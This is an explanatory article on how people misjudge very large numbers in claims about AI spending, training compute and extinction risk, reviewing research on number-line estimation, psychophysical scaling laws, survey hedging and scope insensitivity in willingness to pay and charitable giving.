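# How people misperceive very large magnitudes in claims about AI investment and risk

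## What are the large numbers in claims about AI, and what counts as misjudging them?

Claims about artificial intelligence (AI) often contain numbers that few people encounter in daily life. Companies announce budgets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, regulatory proposals refer to computations of 10^26 steps, and researchers argue over small probabilities of human extinction. Psychologists have studied for decades how people understand, value and extrapolate numbers of this kind. Most of their experiments were about other topics, such as government budgets, populations and pollution, so applying the results to AI requires an inference that is safer for some numbers than for others.

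The dollar figures mostly describe capital expenditure, the money a company spends in a given period on lasting assets such as data centers and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If all eight billion people alive each did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do 10^26.

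Claims about AI also include probabilities of catastrophe. A forecaster might put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1%, or "1 in 100". The 1% is only an illustration; real estimates vary widely, partly because surveys differ in how they pose the question. The probability is small but the loss is enormous, and a reader has to judge both.

### Where the concern came from

Concern about misjudging large numbers predates the AI boom. In *On Number Numbness*, a *Scientific American* column, Douglas Hofstadter (1982) told of a professor who announces that the earth will fall into the sun in about a billion years. A frightened listener asks to hear the figure again and is relieved, having first heard "a million". Hofstadter found it hilarious that anyone could have a gut reaction to the difference between two such numbers. More seriously, he saw the same kind of joke in a newspaper headline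 that put defense spending at $1 trillion over four years, and thought most citizens would probably miss it. According to Brubaker's *How big is a billion*, Hofstadter called the underlying problem "innumeracy", by analogy with illiteracy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this worry to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), written as a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter reviews experiments on human judgment and draws lessons for people who estimate the risk of global disasters. Yudkowsky argued that when a possible death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million, our determination to prevent it does not grow tenfold. The change merely adds "one more zero on paper". In a passage of the published chapter that Stafforini reproduces, Yudkowsky added that the worst catastrophes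 in written history killed tens of millions of people. Much larger tolls, especially extinction, seem to trigger "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

The experiments behind the first of these claims were about drowned birds, polluted lakes and drinking water. Yudkowsky extrapolates from them to extinction, and the remark about a different mode of thinking is an observation of how people talk.

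### Orders of magnitude, scales, rates and expected value

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A billion is three orders of magnitude above a million, and a trillion is three above a billion. In the Los Angeles Times article *Illiteracy in Math Can Add Up to Negative Life, Professor Says*, the mathematician John Allen Paulos illustrates these differences with seconds. A million seconds is eleven and a half days, a billion is almost 32 years, and a trillion is about 32,000 years.

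When numbers are written as powers of ten, large changes look small because the exponent counts orders of magnitude. Anthropic used to describe 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Changing the exponent from 26 to 25 lowers the threshold by 90%.

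On a linear scale, such as a ruler, equal distances represent equal differences. On a logarithmic scale they represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100; Scientific American's *A Natural Log* compares this kind of scale to a slide rule. Suppose a one-meter line shows amounts of money up to $1 trillion. If the line is linear and starts at zero, $740 billion is 74 centimeters from the start, $1 billion is one millimeter from it, and $1 million is a thousandth of a millimeter from it, too close to see. If the line is logarithmic and starts at $1,000, $1 million is at 33 centimeters, $1 billion at 67, and $740 billion at more than 98. Both lines are correct, but a reader who mistakes the logarithmic one for a linear one will conclude that $740 billion is practically a trillion, when the gap is $260 billion.

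Amounts of money can also be given as totals or as rates, and a rate means little without its period. Hofstadter's headline of $1 trillion over four years comes to $250 billion a year. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, expect to spend up to $740 billion over the whole year, and have spent over $2 trillion since they were founded. The largest of these three figures is almost ten times the smallest, though all three describe the same companies buying the same sorts of things.

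Spending commitments, which are contracts or pledges to spend in future, widen the gap again. Five companies (the same four and Oracle) have committed to more than $3 trillion, according to *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Some of that is due soon, and some is for leases that run for up to 30 years. Spread evenly, $3 trillion would be $300 billion a year over ten years or $100 billion a year over thirty. The real schedule is neither of these, and readers can't meaningfully compare the $3 trillion with the $740 billion until they know it.

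Expected value is the tool for combining a probability with a loss or a gain: multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Yudkowsky describes an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. Its expected value is

0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $9.80 − $20 = −$10.20

so the investor loses about ten dollars per round on average, while winning in 49 rounds out of 50. For a catastrophe the sum has the same form. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and a 0.1% chance has an expected toll of 8 million. An order of magnitude in the probability therefore counts for exactly as much as an order of magnitude in the number of deaths, although 1% and 0.1% may both register simply as "unlikely".

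Expected value is an average over many imagined repetitions, but extinction can happen only once. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much expected value should guide decisions about extinction risk. Researchers still usually use it as the standard when they call a response to risk disproportionate, so those judgments are also open to dispute.

### Five different errors

Someone who complains that people cannot grasp large numbers may mean any of five errors. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and they need different remedies.

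A reader may fail to tell two numbers apart, as when someone reads "$740 million" in one article and "$740 billion" in another and takes both to mean "a lot of money". A researcher can test for this error by changing the figure in a text and checking whether readers notice.

A reader may also know that a trillion is more than a billion and still misjudge how much more. The science magazine Nautilus gives the example of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much basic research. It received $7.463 billion for 2016, a year in which the US government spent $3.54 trillion. Its share was 0.2%, but the agency looks like a large item in the budget to someone who feels that billions and trillions are fairly close. The reader has both figures, so the mistake does not come from missing information. Experiments measure this kind of error directly by having people mark numbers on a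 line.

Judging how much a number matters is different from judging where it falls on a scale. The listener in Hofstadter's joke knew that a billion is more than a million, but reacted too strongly to the difference. Yudkowsky's complaint about the extra zero is that people react too little. They understand that 100 million deaths are ten times 10 million, but they are barely more concerned. Whether this is an error depends on what the response ought to be. A second million dollars may reasonably matter less to a household than the first. It is much harder to argue that a second million deaths matter less than the first million, so studies of lives at risk carry more weight here than studies of money.

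Another kind of mistake occurs when people project growth, and they can make it even if they read the starting figure and the growth rate correctly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. As an illustration, if this pace held for five years, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98. A person who instead adds the first year's increase again each year gets a factor of 8.5, which is more than an order of magnitude too low.

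Finally, a person may not know the figure. Someone who guesses that the four companies will spend $50 billion in 2026 is wrong by more than a factor of ten, but may have no trouble with large numbers. Learning the correct figure corrects this ignorance, but it doesn't remove a bias, which is a systematic tendency in how people process what they know.

### How a survey can mistake one for the other

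When people misestimate a quantity in a survey, the size of their error is not a reliable measure of prejudice or misinformation, though researchers often treat it as one. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) shows that the error can arise at any of three stages: in the information a person has received, in the perception they form from it, or in translating that perception into a number.

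Their case was the well-known finding that people wildly overestimate minorities. In one poll, Americans put the gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender share of the population at over 20%, when the true share was closer to 3%. Landy and colleagues proposed that an unsure respondent sensibly hedges, shifting the answer from what they perceive toward a typical value. They wrote the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

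reported = γ × perceived + (1 − γ) × typical

The weight γ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, people report exactly what they perceive, and at 0 they report the typical value whatever they perceive. Suppose a respondent correctly perceives a share of 3%, regards 50% as typical, and gives the two equal weight. In log-odds, 3% is −3.48 and 50% is 0. The midpoint is −1.74, which converts back to about 15%. This respondent therefore reports about five times the true share despite perceiving it correctly.

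Landy and colleagues then applied the model to existing surveys. In the first, 11,527 people in 14 countries had estimated the proportion of their compatriots who were immigrants, Muslims, over 65 and so on. They overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones on 95 of 98 items. Allowing for hedging reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. In every country, respondents overestimated the share of immigrants, in some by a factor of eight, yet most of those estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size. In a second survey, of 38,339 people in 20 European countries, the same adjustment reduced the typical error from 9 points to 5. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) again traced the American overestimates to general features of thinking.

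The good fit does not mean that the public knows the right figures, because Landy and colleagues assumed accurate perceptions and fitted the strength of the hedging to the answers they wanted to explain. A respondent who knows almost nothing would also give answers near the middle. The result does show that researchers cannot tell from a large error alone whether a respondent is prejudiced, misinformed or just unsure.

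Older evidence about risk is ambiguous in the same way. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and a follow-up in which the errors tracked how heavily newspapers covered each cause. The follow-up suggests that people had distorted information, but hedging would also make estimates too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Both may have contributed.

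None of these surveys asked about AI, and the model fits some claims about AI better than others. It deals with proportions, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and psychologists have used closely related equations for judgments of probability. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what may happen when someone puts a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. An unsure respondent who privately thinks the chance is tiny could write down something much larger. Dollars and computing operations have no upper limit, so the equation does not apply to them without changes. For those quantities, a researcher can make sure respondents know the figures by stating them first, then ask for a comparison, such as what fraction one is of the other. Researchers cannot do this for the chance of extinction, because nobody knows the true value, but they can test whether the same people give consistent answers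 when the question changes form.

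## How does the mind represent millions, billions and trillions?

People who know that a figure is 730 billion still have to form a sense of how much that is. Psychologists describe this step with formulas first devised for sensations such as brightness, and they test the formulas by asking people to mark numbers on a line. The tests used dots, tones and plain numbers, not claims about AI.

### The laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens

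Weber's law, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber, concerns the smallest change that a person can notice. According to the law, this change is a fixed fraction of the starting quantity:

ΔN / N = w

Here N is the starting quantity, ΔN is the smallest noticeable change and w is a constant. If w is 0.1, a person can barely tell 1 million from 1.1 million, 1 billion from 1.1 billion, and 1 trillion from 1.1 trillion. The smallest noticeable change is 100,000 for a million and 100 billion for a trillion.

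Something similar happens with written digits. People are slower and make more mistakes comparing 9 with 7 than 9 with 5, as Kanayet and Opfer (2009) note in *Why Children's Number-line Estimates Follow Fechner's Law*. They also do worse on 9 and 7 than on 5 and 3, although the difference is 2 both times. To explain this, Moyer and Landauer (1967), as summarized in *How numbers mean*, proposed that the mind treats a digit as a magnitude, much like a physical one, and that the ratio between two magnitudes determines how easily a person can tell them apart. Readers can still tell $740 billion from $741 billion by looking at the digits, but Weber's law describes how alike the two amounts feel.

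Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation on Weber's law by adding an assumption: every just noticeable change adds the same amount to the sensation. Since those changes grow in proportion to N, the sensation S grows with the logarithm of N:

S = k × log(N / N₀)

N₀ is the quantity at which sensation begins, and k sets the units. If w is 0.1, each noticeable step multiplies the quantity by 1.1. About 72 of these steps multiply it by 1,000, so it takes about 72 steps to go from a million to a billion and another 72 to go from a billion to a trillion.

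The twentieth-century psychologist S. S. Stevens used a power instead of a logarithm:

S = a × N^β

*Developmental change in numerical estimation* (Slusser, Santiago and Barth, 2013) explains that the exponent β depends on the kind of stimulus, such as brightness, area or length. If β is 1, the sensation is proportional to the quantity. If β is less than 1, a thousandfold increase in the quantity multiplies the sensation by less than 1,000 (by 1,000^β).

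These formulas put a billion at very different points on a line from a million to a trillion. The exponents in the table are illustrative, and the logarithmic row sets both k and N₀ to 1.

| Formula | S for 1 million | S for 1 billion | S for 1 trillion | Position of 1 billion between the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (β = 1) | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Stevens, β = 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1 million | 3% |
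| Stevens, β = 0.1 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 33% |
| Fechner | 6 | 9 | 12 | 50% |

Under Fechner's formula, the step from a million to a billion feels as big as the step from a billion to a trillion. Under Stevens's formula with an exponent of 0.5, the second step feels about 32 times as big as the first. Smaller exponents move a billion closer to the midpoint between a million and a trillion, so people's answers can make it hard to tell a power function from a logarithmic one.

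### Children and the Mundurucu

In the number-line task, a person marks where a given number belongs on a blank line with a number at each end. Researchers who use the task to study the mind's scale for numbers usually assume that the marks reproduce that scale. Most of the later argument is about this assumption.

Siegler and Opfer (2003), in *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, gave the task to second, fourth and sixth graders and to adults, using lines from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 1,000. On the 0-to-1,000 line, nearly all the second graders and about half the fourth graders spaced their answers logarithmically, while almost all the sixth graders and adults spaced them linearly. A child whose answers perfectly fit Kanayet and Opfer's formula for the logarithmic pattern on this line would put 150 where 725 belongs.

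The same second graders gave more linear answers on the line from 0 to 100. Siegler and Opfer concluded that a child has several ways of representing numbers, and that context influences which one the child uses. Their result is therefore poor support for the idea that everyone has one logarithmic scale, but it does suggest that people compress unfamiliar ranges, which is more relevant to trillions of dollars.

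Western children see rulers and numbered elevator buttons from an early age, so their answers can't show what people do without such training. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues therefore tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling (*Log or Linear?*, 2008). Each participant saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. The researchers presented other quantities as dots, tones, Mundurucu words or Portuguese words, and the participant pointed to where each belonged on the line. In a separate round, the line ran from 10 to 100 dots.

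The Mundurucu put smaller quantities to the left of larger ones, as Americans do, but spaced the smaller ones farther apart. They treated 3 or 4 as the middle of the range from 1 to 10, instead of 5 or 6, which is close to the logarithmic midpoint of about 3.2. American adults placed number words linearly, and did the same with sets of up to ten dots, which they could count. When they had to judge 10 to 100 dots or a series of tones, their answers were partly logarithmic too.

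The Mundurucu with the most schooling placed Portuguese number words linearly but Mundurucu words for the same quantities logarithmically. Dehaene and colleagues inferred that the logarithmic layout is a universal intuition and the linear one a cultural invention. They also suggested that a logarithmic representation may "remain dormant in all of us for very large numbers". That suggestion links their work to billions, but they tested no quantity larger than 100.

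Later studies raise problems for both parts of the inference. *Log or Linear?* treated a line from small to large as something people everywhere understand. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group of Papua New Guinea* points out that many traditional ways of assigning numbers to places, such as counting on the body, do not work like a line. On an open hand, the gap between thumb and index finger is much wider than that between index and middle finger, yet each gap stands for one unit. *More linear than log?* (2022) tested three- to five-year-olds with sets of objects instead of numerals, and a linear model fitted their answers better than a logarithmic one, though the logarithmic layout should be clearest in the youngest children if it comes first in life.

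### What American adults do with the words

In 2013, David Landy, one of the psychologists behind the hedging model of demographic errors, worked with Silbert and Goldin to extend the task to much larger numbers. They asked American adults to place numbers on lines that ran from thousands to billions and beyond. About half the participants' placements were close to linear, Nautilus reports. About 35% of participants showed the segmented linear pattern: they put thousand, million, billion and trillion at equal steps and spaced the numbers between them linearly. These shares are rough because the samples were not large.

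On a line from 1 thousand to 1 billion, 1 million belongs about 0.1% of the way along:

(1,000,000 − 1,000) / (1,000,000,000 − 1,000) ≈ 0.001

On a meter-long line, 1 million belongs a millimeter from the left end. People with the segmented pattern put it near the middle, about half a meter away. A logarithmic scale also puts it in the middle, so telling the two apart requires seeing where a person places other numbers.

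| Number to place | Linear (correct) | Segmented linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.05% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 million | 50% | 75% | 95% |

Someone who places 500 million at 75% of the line has a good grasp of its size relative to a billion but almost none of its size relative to a million. The mistake is in how much of the line they give each number word. Nautilus reports that Landy's participants were generally very good at comparing 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. The segmented pattern predicts this, because on a segmented line from 1 million to 1 trillion, 980 million falls at 49% and 2 billion at just over 50%, even though 2 billion is about twice as large.

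Writing the numbers out with all their zeros did not help, and Landy's unpublished work suggested that powers of ten can cause even more confusion. If that holds up, people may easily misunderstand statements about training compute, which nearly always use powers of ten. Landy, Silbert and Goldin also described imaginary political situations to their participants, and those whose errors followed the segmented pattern tended to be more optimistic about strategies that would achieve very little.

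The 2013 result seemed to show that most people ignored the number words and a minority were misled by them. Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar revised this view in *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (2017). They reasoned that if people treat "thousands", "millions" and "billions" as categories, both their marks on the line and their response times should jump near the boundaries. They found such jumps in most or all participants. Inaccurate participants moved their answers toward the center of each category, while accurate ones exaggerated the differences within a category. So even people who do well on the task seem to use the words to divide up the line.

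People are sometimes almost as accurate with large ranges as with small ones. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) gave 592 German speakers a number line that ran either to 1,000 or to 100 million. The typical error was 6% of the target number on the short line and 7% on the long one. Kreis and colleagues suspect that people dropped the zeros, although Landy's numbers also ended in zeros and people still made errors. They also suggest that a line to 100 million may be too short to produce such errors, since Landy's went to a billion. Almost all the numbers on their line were in the millions, so participants rarely had to relate one number word to another, which may be where people go wrong.

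### The same patterns with AI-sized sums

Suppose a reader has to place $730 billion, roughly what the four big technology companies expect to spend in 2026, on a line from $1 billion to $10.3 trillion, along with $41 billion for comparison. The linear positions are

(41 − 1) / (10,300 − 1) ≈ 0.4%

(730 − 1) / (10,300 − 1) ≈ 7%

and the logarithmic ones are

log 41 / log 10,300 ≈ 40%

log 730 / log 10,300 ≈ 71%

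Both sums are near the left end of the linear line, where $730 billion is about 18 times as far along as $41 billion. On the logarithmic line, $730 billion is less than twice as far along.

A reader with a strictly segmented pattern would place the sums differently. For that reader, the step from a trillion to a quadrillion would be as long as the step from a billion to a trillion. Since $10.3 trillion is less than 1% of the way from a trillion to a quadrillion, the billions would fill nearly the whole line, with $41 billion at 4% and $730 billion at 72%. The reader would judge $41 billion to be small, which is roughly right, but would think $730 billion was most of the way to $10.3 trillion. A reader who instead gave the trillions half the line would put the two sums at 2% and 36%. These positions are calculations, and people given real AI budgets might not place the sums in any of these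 ways.

### An inner scale or knowledge of the words?

Chesney and Matthews (2013), in *Knowledge on the line*, got logarithmic-looking answers from people who can certainly place numbers linearly. They asked 34 students at the University of Notre Dame to place ordinary numbers on a line from 0 to .999 × 10^4.5. The right end is about 31,600, but nobody in the pilot tests worked this out, and most thought it was 10,000. A student who thinks the line ends at 10,000 will put 4,960 near the middle, though it belongs 16% of the way along, and will have to put 18,390 at the right-hand end.

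That is roughly what happened. For numbers below 10,000, the students' answers rose 2.8 times as steeply as they should have, and above 10,000 they were almost flat. A logarithmic curve accounted for 92% of the variation in the typical answers and a straight line for 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two straight lines with a break at 10,000 accounted for over 99%. After the researchers showed the students one slide marking the number that belongs in the middle of the line, a single straight line accounted for 99% of the variation and a logarithmic curve for 69%.

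In a second experiment with 24 students, the line ended at about 25,000. Half the students said afterward that they had taken the end to be 10,000 or just under, and only three came close to the true value. An earlier version of the study, which Matthews and Chesney (2011) reported in *Straightening Up*, found the pattern in individual students' answers, not just in the averages. Below 10,000, the answers of 22 of the 32 students rose at least twice as steeply as they should have.

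Chesney and Matthews call their result an existence proof that answers can follow a logarithmic curve even if no logarithmic scale produced them, because not knowing a symbol's value can produce the same curve. They suspect this happens with children, many of whom cannot name the numerals they are asked to place, but they admit that this is speculation. A child may also be missing much more than the one fact an adult lacks when misreading an odd exponent.

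Kanayet and Opfer had already argued against the idea that unfamiliarity explains the children's answers. If second graders lump all large numbers together, as the familiarity model assumes, they should bunch their marks on a line from 900 to 1,000. But 17 second graders tested on this line spread their marks out. The logarithmic model's predictions were off from their typical answers by 8 units on average, and the familiarity model's by 75. This is decent evidence against complete bunching, though from very few children. It is weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale, because 1,000 is only 11% more than 900, and a logarithmic curve is almost straight over that range. A straight line fitted the answers practically as well.

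Slusser and colleagues argue that both camps have misunderstood the task. Since the line has two ends, people judge a proportion, and their errors come from comparing the number with the whole line. On a line from 0 to R, the simplest version of this account predicts that a person will put x at

x^β / (x^β + (R − x)^β)

as a fraction of the line's length. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, or a reversed one, and in their study of children aged five to ten it fitted better than the shift from logarithmic to linear did in every age group. It does not easily explain Landy's adults, however. On a line from 0 to 1 billion with β at 0.5, already a strong distortion, the formula puts 1 million at 3%. To bring it anywhere near the middle, β would have to be close to zero, and then people would put almost every number near the middle, 500 million and 2 million alike. The participants with the segmented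 pattern did nothing of the sort.

For large numbers, knowledge of the words therefore seems a better explanation than a logarithmic scale, though Chesney and Matthews did not test words such as "billion". Most adults know that thousand, million, billion and trillion come in that order. Someone who knows the order but is unsure of the ratios may well space the words evenly, which produces the segmented pattern. A logarithmic scale would not produce this pattern, because it would also compress the numbers between the words. It also doesn't explain why about half of adults get the answers roughly right.

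The idea that "the brain is logarithmic" is a poor explanation of why someone confuses $740 million with $740 billion. Individual neurons do respond most to a particular number of items, and their responses to other numbers fall off symmetrically on a logarithmic axis, as Dehaene and colleagues describe. But this finding is about perceived quantities, and people don't perceive a billion dollars directly. Even with two-digit numbers, adults' final answers are essentially linear when they place the numbers on a number line. Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, tracked people's fingers as they moved toward the line and saw a logarithmic pattern only briefly during the movement. It arose because people process small numbers faster, so the finger turned toward its target sooner.

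If people misjudge large numbers because of a fixed inner scale, the error would be hard to correct, and readers would still feel that a billion is close to a trillion after learning that it isn't. If they only lack knowledge, a reference point should help, as one slide did for the Notre Dame students. But the students' mistake was probably easy to correct, and training on large numbers may not work as well outside the laboratory.

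### Does efficient coding settle the dispute?

Efficient coding is the theory that a brain with limited capacity devotes most of its precision to the quantities it encounters most often. In a related proposal, Dehaene and colleagues suggested in 2008 that evolution may have favored a logarithmic code because it is compact. Such a code covers several orders of magnitude with the same relative precision.

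Suppose the brain can distinguish only 100 levels of quantity. It uses them most fully if each comes up equally often. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in speech and writing, so suppose that the frequency of a number N is proportional to 1/N, which makes 10 ten times as common as 100. The share of numbers encountered that fall between A and B is then proportional to log(B/A), so the best scale is logarithmic, with the same number of levels for every order of magnitude. If the frequencies fall more steeply or more gently than 1/N, a different scale is best.

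On this theory, the brain's scale is logarithmic because of the numbers the brain has to deal with. If the brain can also adjust its scale within a lifetime, people who work with unusual numbers should develop unusual scales. Priyamvada Natarajan, an astrophysicist at Yale, told Nautilus that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the sun than of an ounce, because she treats the sun's mass as a unit. Her anecdote fits the efficient coding and familiarity explanations equally well.

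Another, deeper problem with using efficient coding to choose between the two explanations is that it is about precision, meaning how well a person can tell two quantities apart. As Dotan and Dehaene point out, a logarithmic scale with constant noise accounts for people's behavior exactly as well as a linear scale on which the noise grows in proportion to the number. On either scale, 1 million and 1.1 million are as easy to tell apart as 1 billion and 1.1 billion. The scales differ in where 1 million lies between 1 thousand and 1 billion, which a researcher cannot work out from precision alone. The researcher also needs a theory of how people turn an inner signal into a mark on a line. That theory has to allow for the link between words and quantities, which shifts gradually within one person, as Vul, Barner and Sullivan (2013) found in *Slow drift of individuals' magnitude-to-number mapping*.

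In 2025, researchers still disagreed about what people's marks on a number line show. *Money counts*, a study that compares sums of money with plain numbers, repeats the objection that people may solve the task by a strategy such as proportional reasoning, so their marks would not necessarily reveal an inner scale. To separate the explanations for billions and trillions, an experiment would have to change how often people encounter these words without teaching them the ratios, then test whether they place their marks differently.

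## Do people care more when the number at stake is larger?

A person can place 200,000 correctly on a number line and still offer no more money to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Researchers call this scope insensitivity, which means that a response, such as willingness to pay, grows little or not at all with the quantity at stake. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and experiments about animals, refugees and charities. In the studies about human extinction, AI appears only in a list of possible causes.

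### The bird study

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to seek compensation even for people who cared about the coast but would never visit it. An unspoiled coast has no market price, so economists estimate such losses by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something. Exxon funded a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit, to test the method.

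In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues told visitors to two shopping malls that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. They asked the visitors for the most their household would pay for the nets each year through higher prices. Three groups read nearly the same text, but each group's version gave a different number of birds.

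| Birds saved per year | Respondents | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Statistical tests showed no reliable difference between the groups. Desvousges later recalled being surprised because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment, which compared preventing damage from small oil spills with preventing damage from all oil spills, gave similar results.

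Answers within each group ranged from nothing to $1,000 or more, so the averages are compatible with a true increase of up to about $37 between the smallest and the largest number of birds. Even that would be small for a hundred times as many birds, since a proportional increase would have raised the payment from $80 to $8,000.

The percentages printed next to the numbers are a bigger problem. Respondents read that the deaths came to much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the region. Someone who cared about the survival of the population rather than each bird had little reason to pay more for the larger number, because the population would survive in all three cases. We can't tell from the averages how many people thought this way.

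### The economists' reply

The bird study influenced an expert panel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had set up to assess contingent valuation. In 1993 the panel called for a scope test, in which one group values a smaller harm and a separate group values a larger one. A survey passes if the group with the larger harm offers to pay more.

Richard Carson and other economists defended the method. Carson and colleagues conclude in *Contingent Valuation* that careful design can solve many of the method's alleged problems, and that the literature does not generally support the charge that people's answers contradict economic theory. On this view, well-designed surveys often find that people will pay more for a larger amount of a good.

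Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study, was more cautious in a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues' book. He thought it was still difficult to establish whether answers respond to scope. But tests with separate groups are also harder for people than shopping, where they can compare the alternatives. Researchers have increasingly turned to choice experiments, in which respondents choose among several levels of harm. These tend to show more sensitivity to scope, though Boyle cites evidence that they may overstate what people would really pay by a larger margin.

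A survey can pass the scope test with a very small increase, as long as the increase is statistically reliable. To see how small, suppose that the payment follows Stevens's formula, with an exponent β of 1 for a proportionate payment and 0 for a flat one. An increase from $80 to $88 for a hundred times as many birds gives

β = log(88/80) / log(100) ≈ 0.02

Suppose a much larger survey found averages of $80 and $100. It would pass the scope test, but β would be only about 0.05, so ten times as many birds would raise the payment by 12%. So Carson can be right that people respond to scope even if, as Yudkowsky says, their concern does not grow tenfold when the death toll does.

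Economists have a good reason not to demand proportionate answers, because few households could pay $8,000 a year for nets to protect ducks. That reason is weaker when people judge how to spend someone else's money on saving lives.

### Lives saved and lives at risk

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small country choosing among aid programs. Two programs would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. At first, the students compared each water program only with a jobs program and a transportation program. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favored the refugees, the program in the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one in the larger camp averaged −0.20. When the researchers then asked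 which camp was the better place to save lives, 44% chose the smaller one, 14% chose the larger one and 42% had no preference.

In a second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. This would meet a further 45% of the need in a small camp but only 2% in a large one. The students chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. These figures leave out students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

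Practical worries don't seem to explain why the students preferred to help the small camp. They might have feared that a little water would start a riot in a crowd of desperate people, or that disease would spread back to those who had been cured. Those fears should have made them most reluctant to help large camps that had almost no clean water, but they were just as reluctant when 93% of the need there had already been met.

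The third study also shows how much the presentation matters. Its 165 students imagined running a charity and decided how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They considered diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, each on a separate page. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% required the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

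The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 victims, another 15,000 of the 160,000, and another 20,000 of the 290,000. This time, most ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the share of victims saved. Many people who judge by shares when they see one problem at a time will therefore judge by the number of lives when they see the options together.

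### Can compassion fall as the number grows?

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the refugee studies, has long argued that large numbers of victims numb people. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, starts from Mother Teresa's remark, "If I look at the mass I will never act," and argues that most people will go to great lengths to rescue one person whose suffering they notice, but become indifferent to the same person as one of many. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, adds that the value people place on lives may decline, rather than just level off, as the number of victims grows.

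If compassion levels off as the number of victims grows, an appeal for a thousand victims raises about as much as an appeal for ten. If it declines, the larger appeal raises less. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports evidence of both. One sign of decline it cites is that people are less willing to help a fixed number of victims when there are more whom they can't help. The refugee studies are of this kind. Because the number of people saved stayed the same, they do not show that people would rather save fewer lives than more.

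People are more willing to help when an appeal includes a victim's photo, name or story, which is known as the identifiable victim effect. According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, the effect seems to come from feelings, which respond to images and stories but hardly to numbers. A warning that extinction would kill eight billion people identifies no individual victim, so it may move readers less than a report about one injured child, but this is an inference from charity experiments.

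### Why the response is so flat

The simplest explanation is that people respond to a mental image of a typical case. Someone who reads about 200,000 birds pictures one bird soaked in oil and offers an amount that matches how the image makes them feel. They would offer the same amount for 2,000 birds because they would picture the same bird.

In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) found that people who relied on feeling to value something distinguished between something and nothing, but hardly between a little and a lot, while people who relied on calculation were more evenly sensitive to the amount. *Frozen by stress* describes one experiment in which participants offered about as much to save one panda as to save four when the presentation was emotional. It also mentions a finding that reminders of death make people less sensitive to scope. If that applies to warnings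 about extinction, the subject may make the numbers harder to take in.

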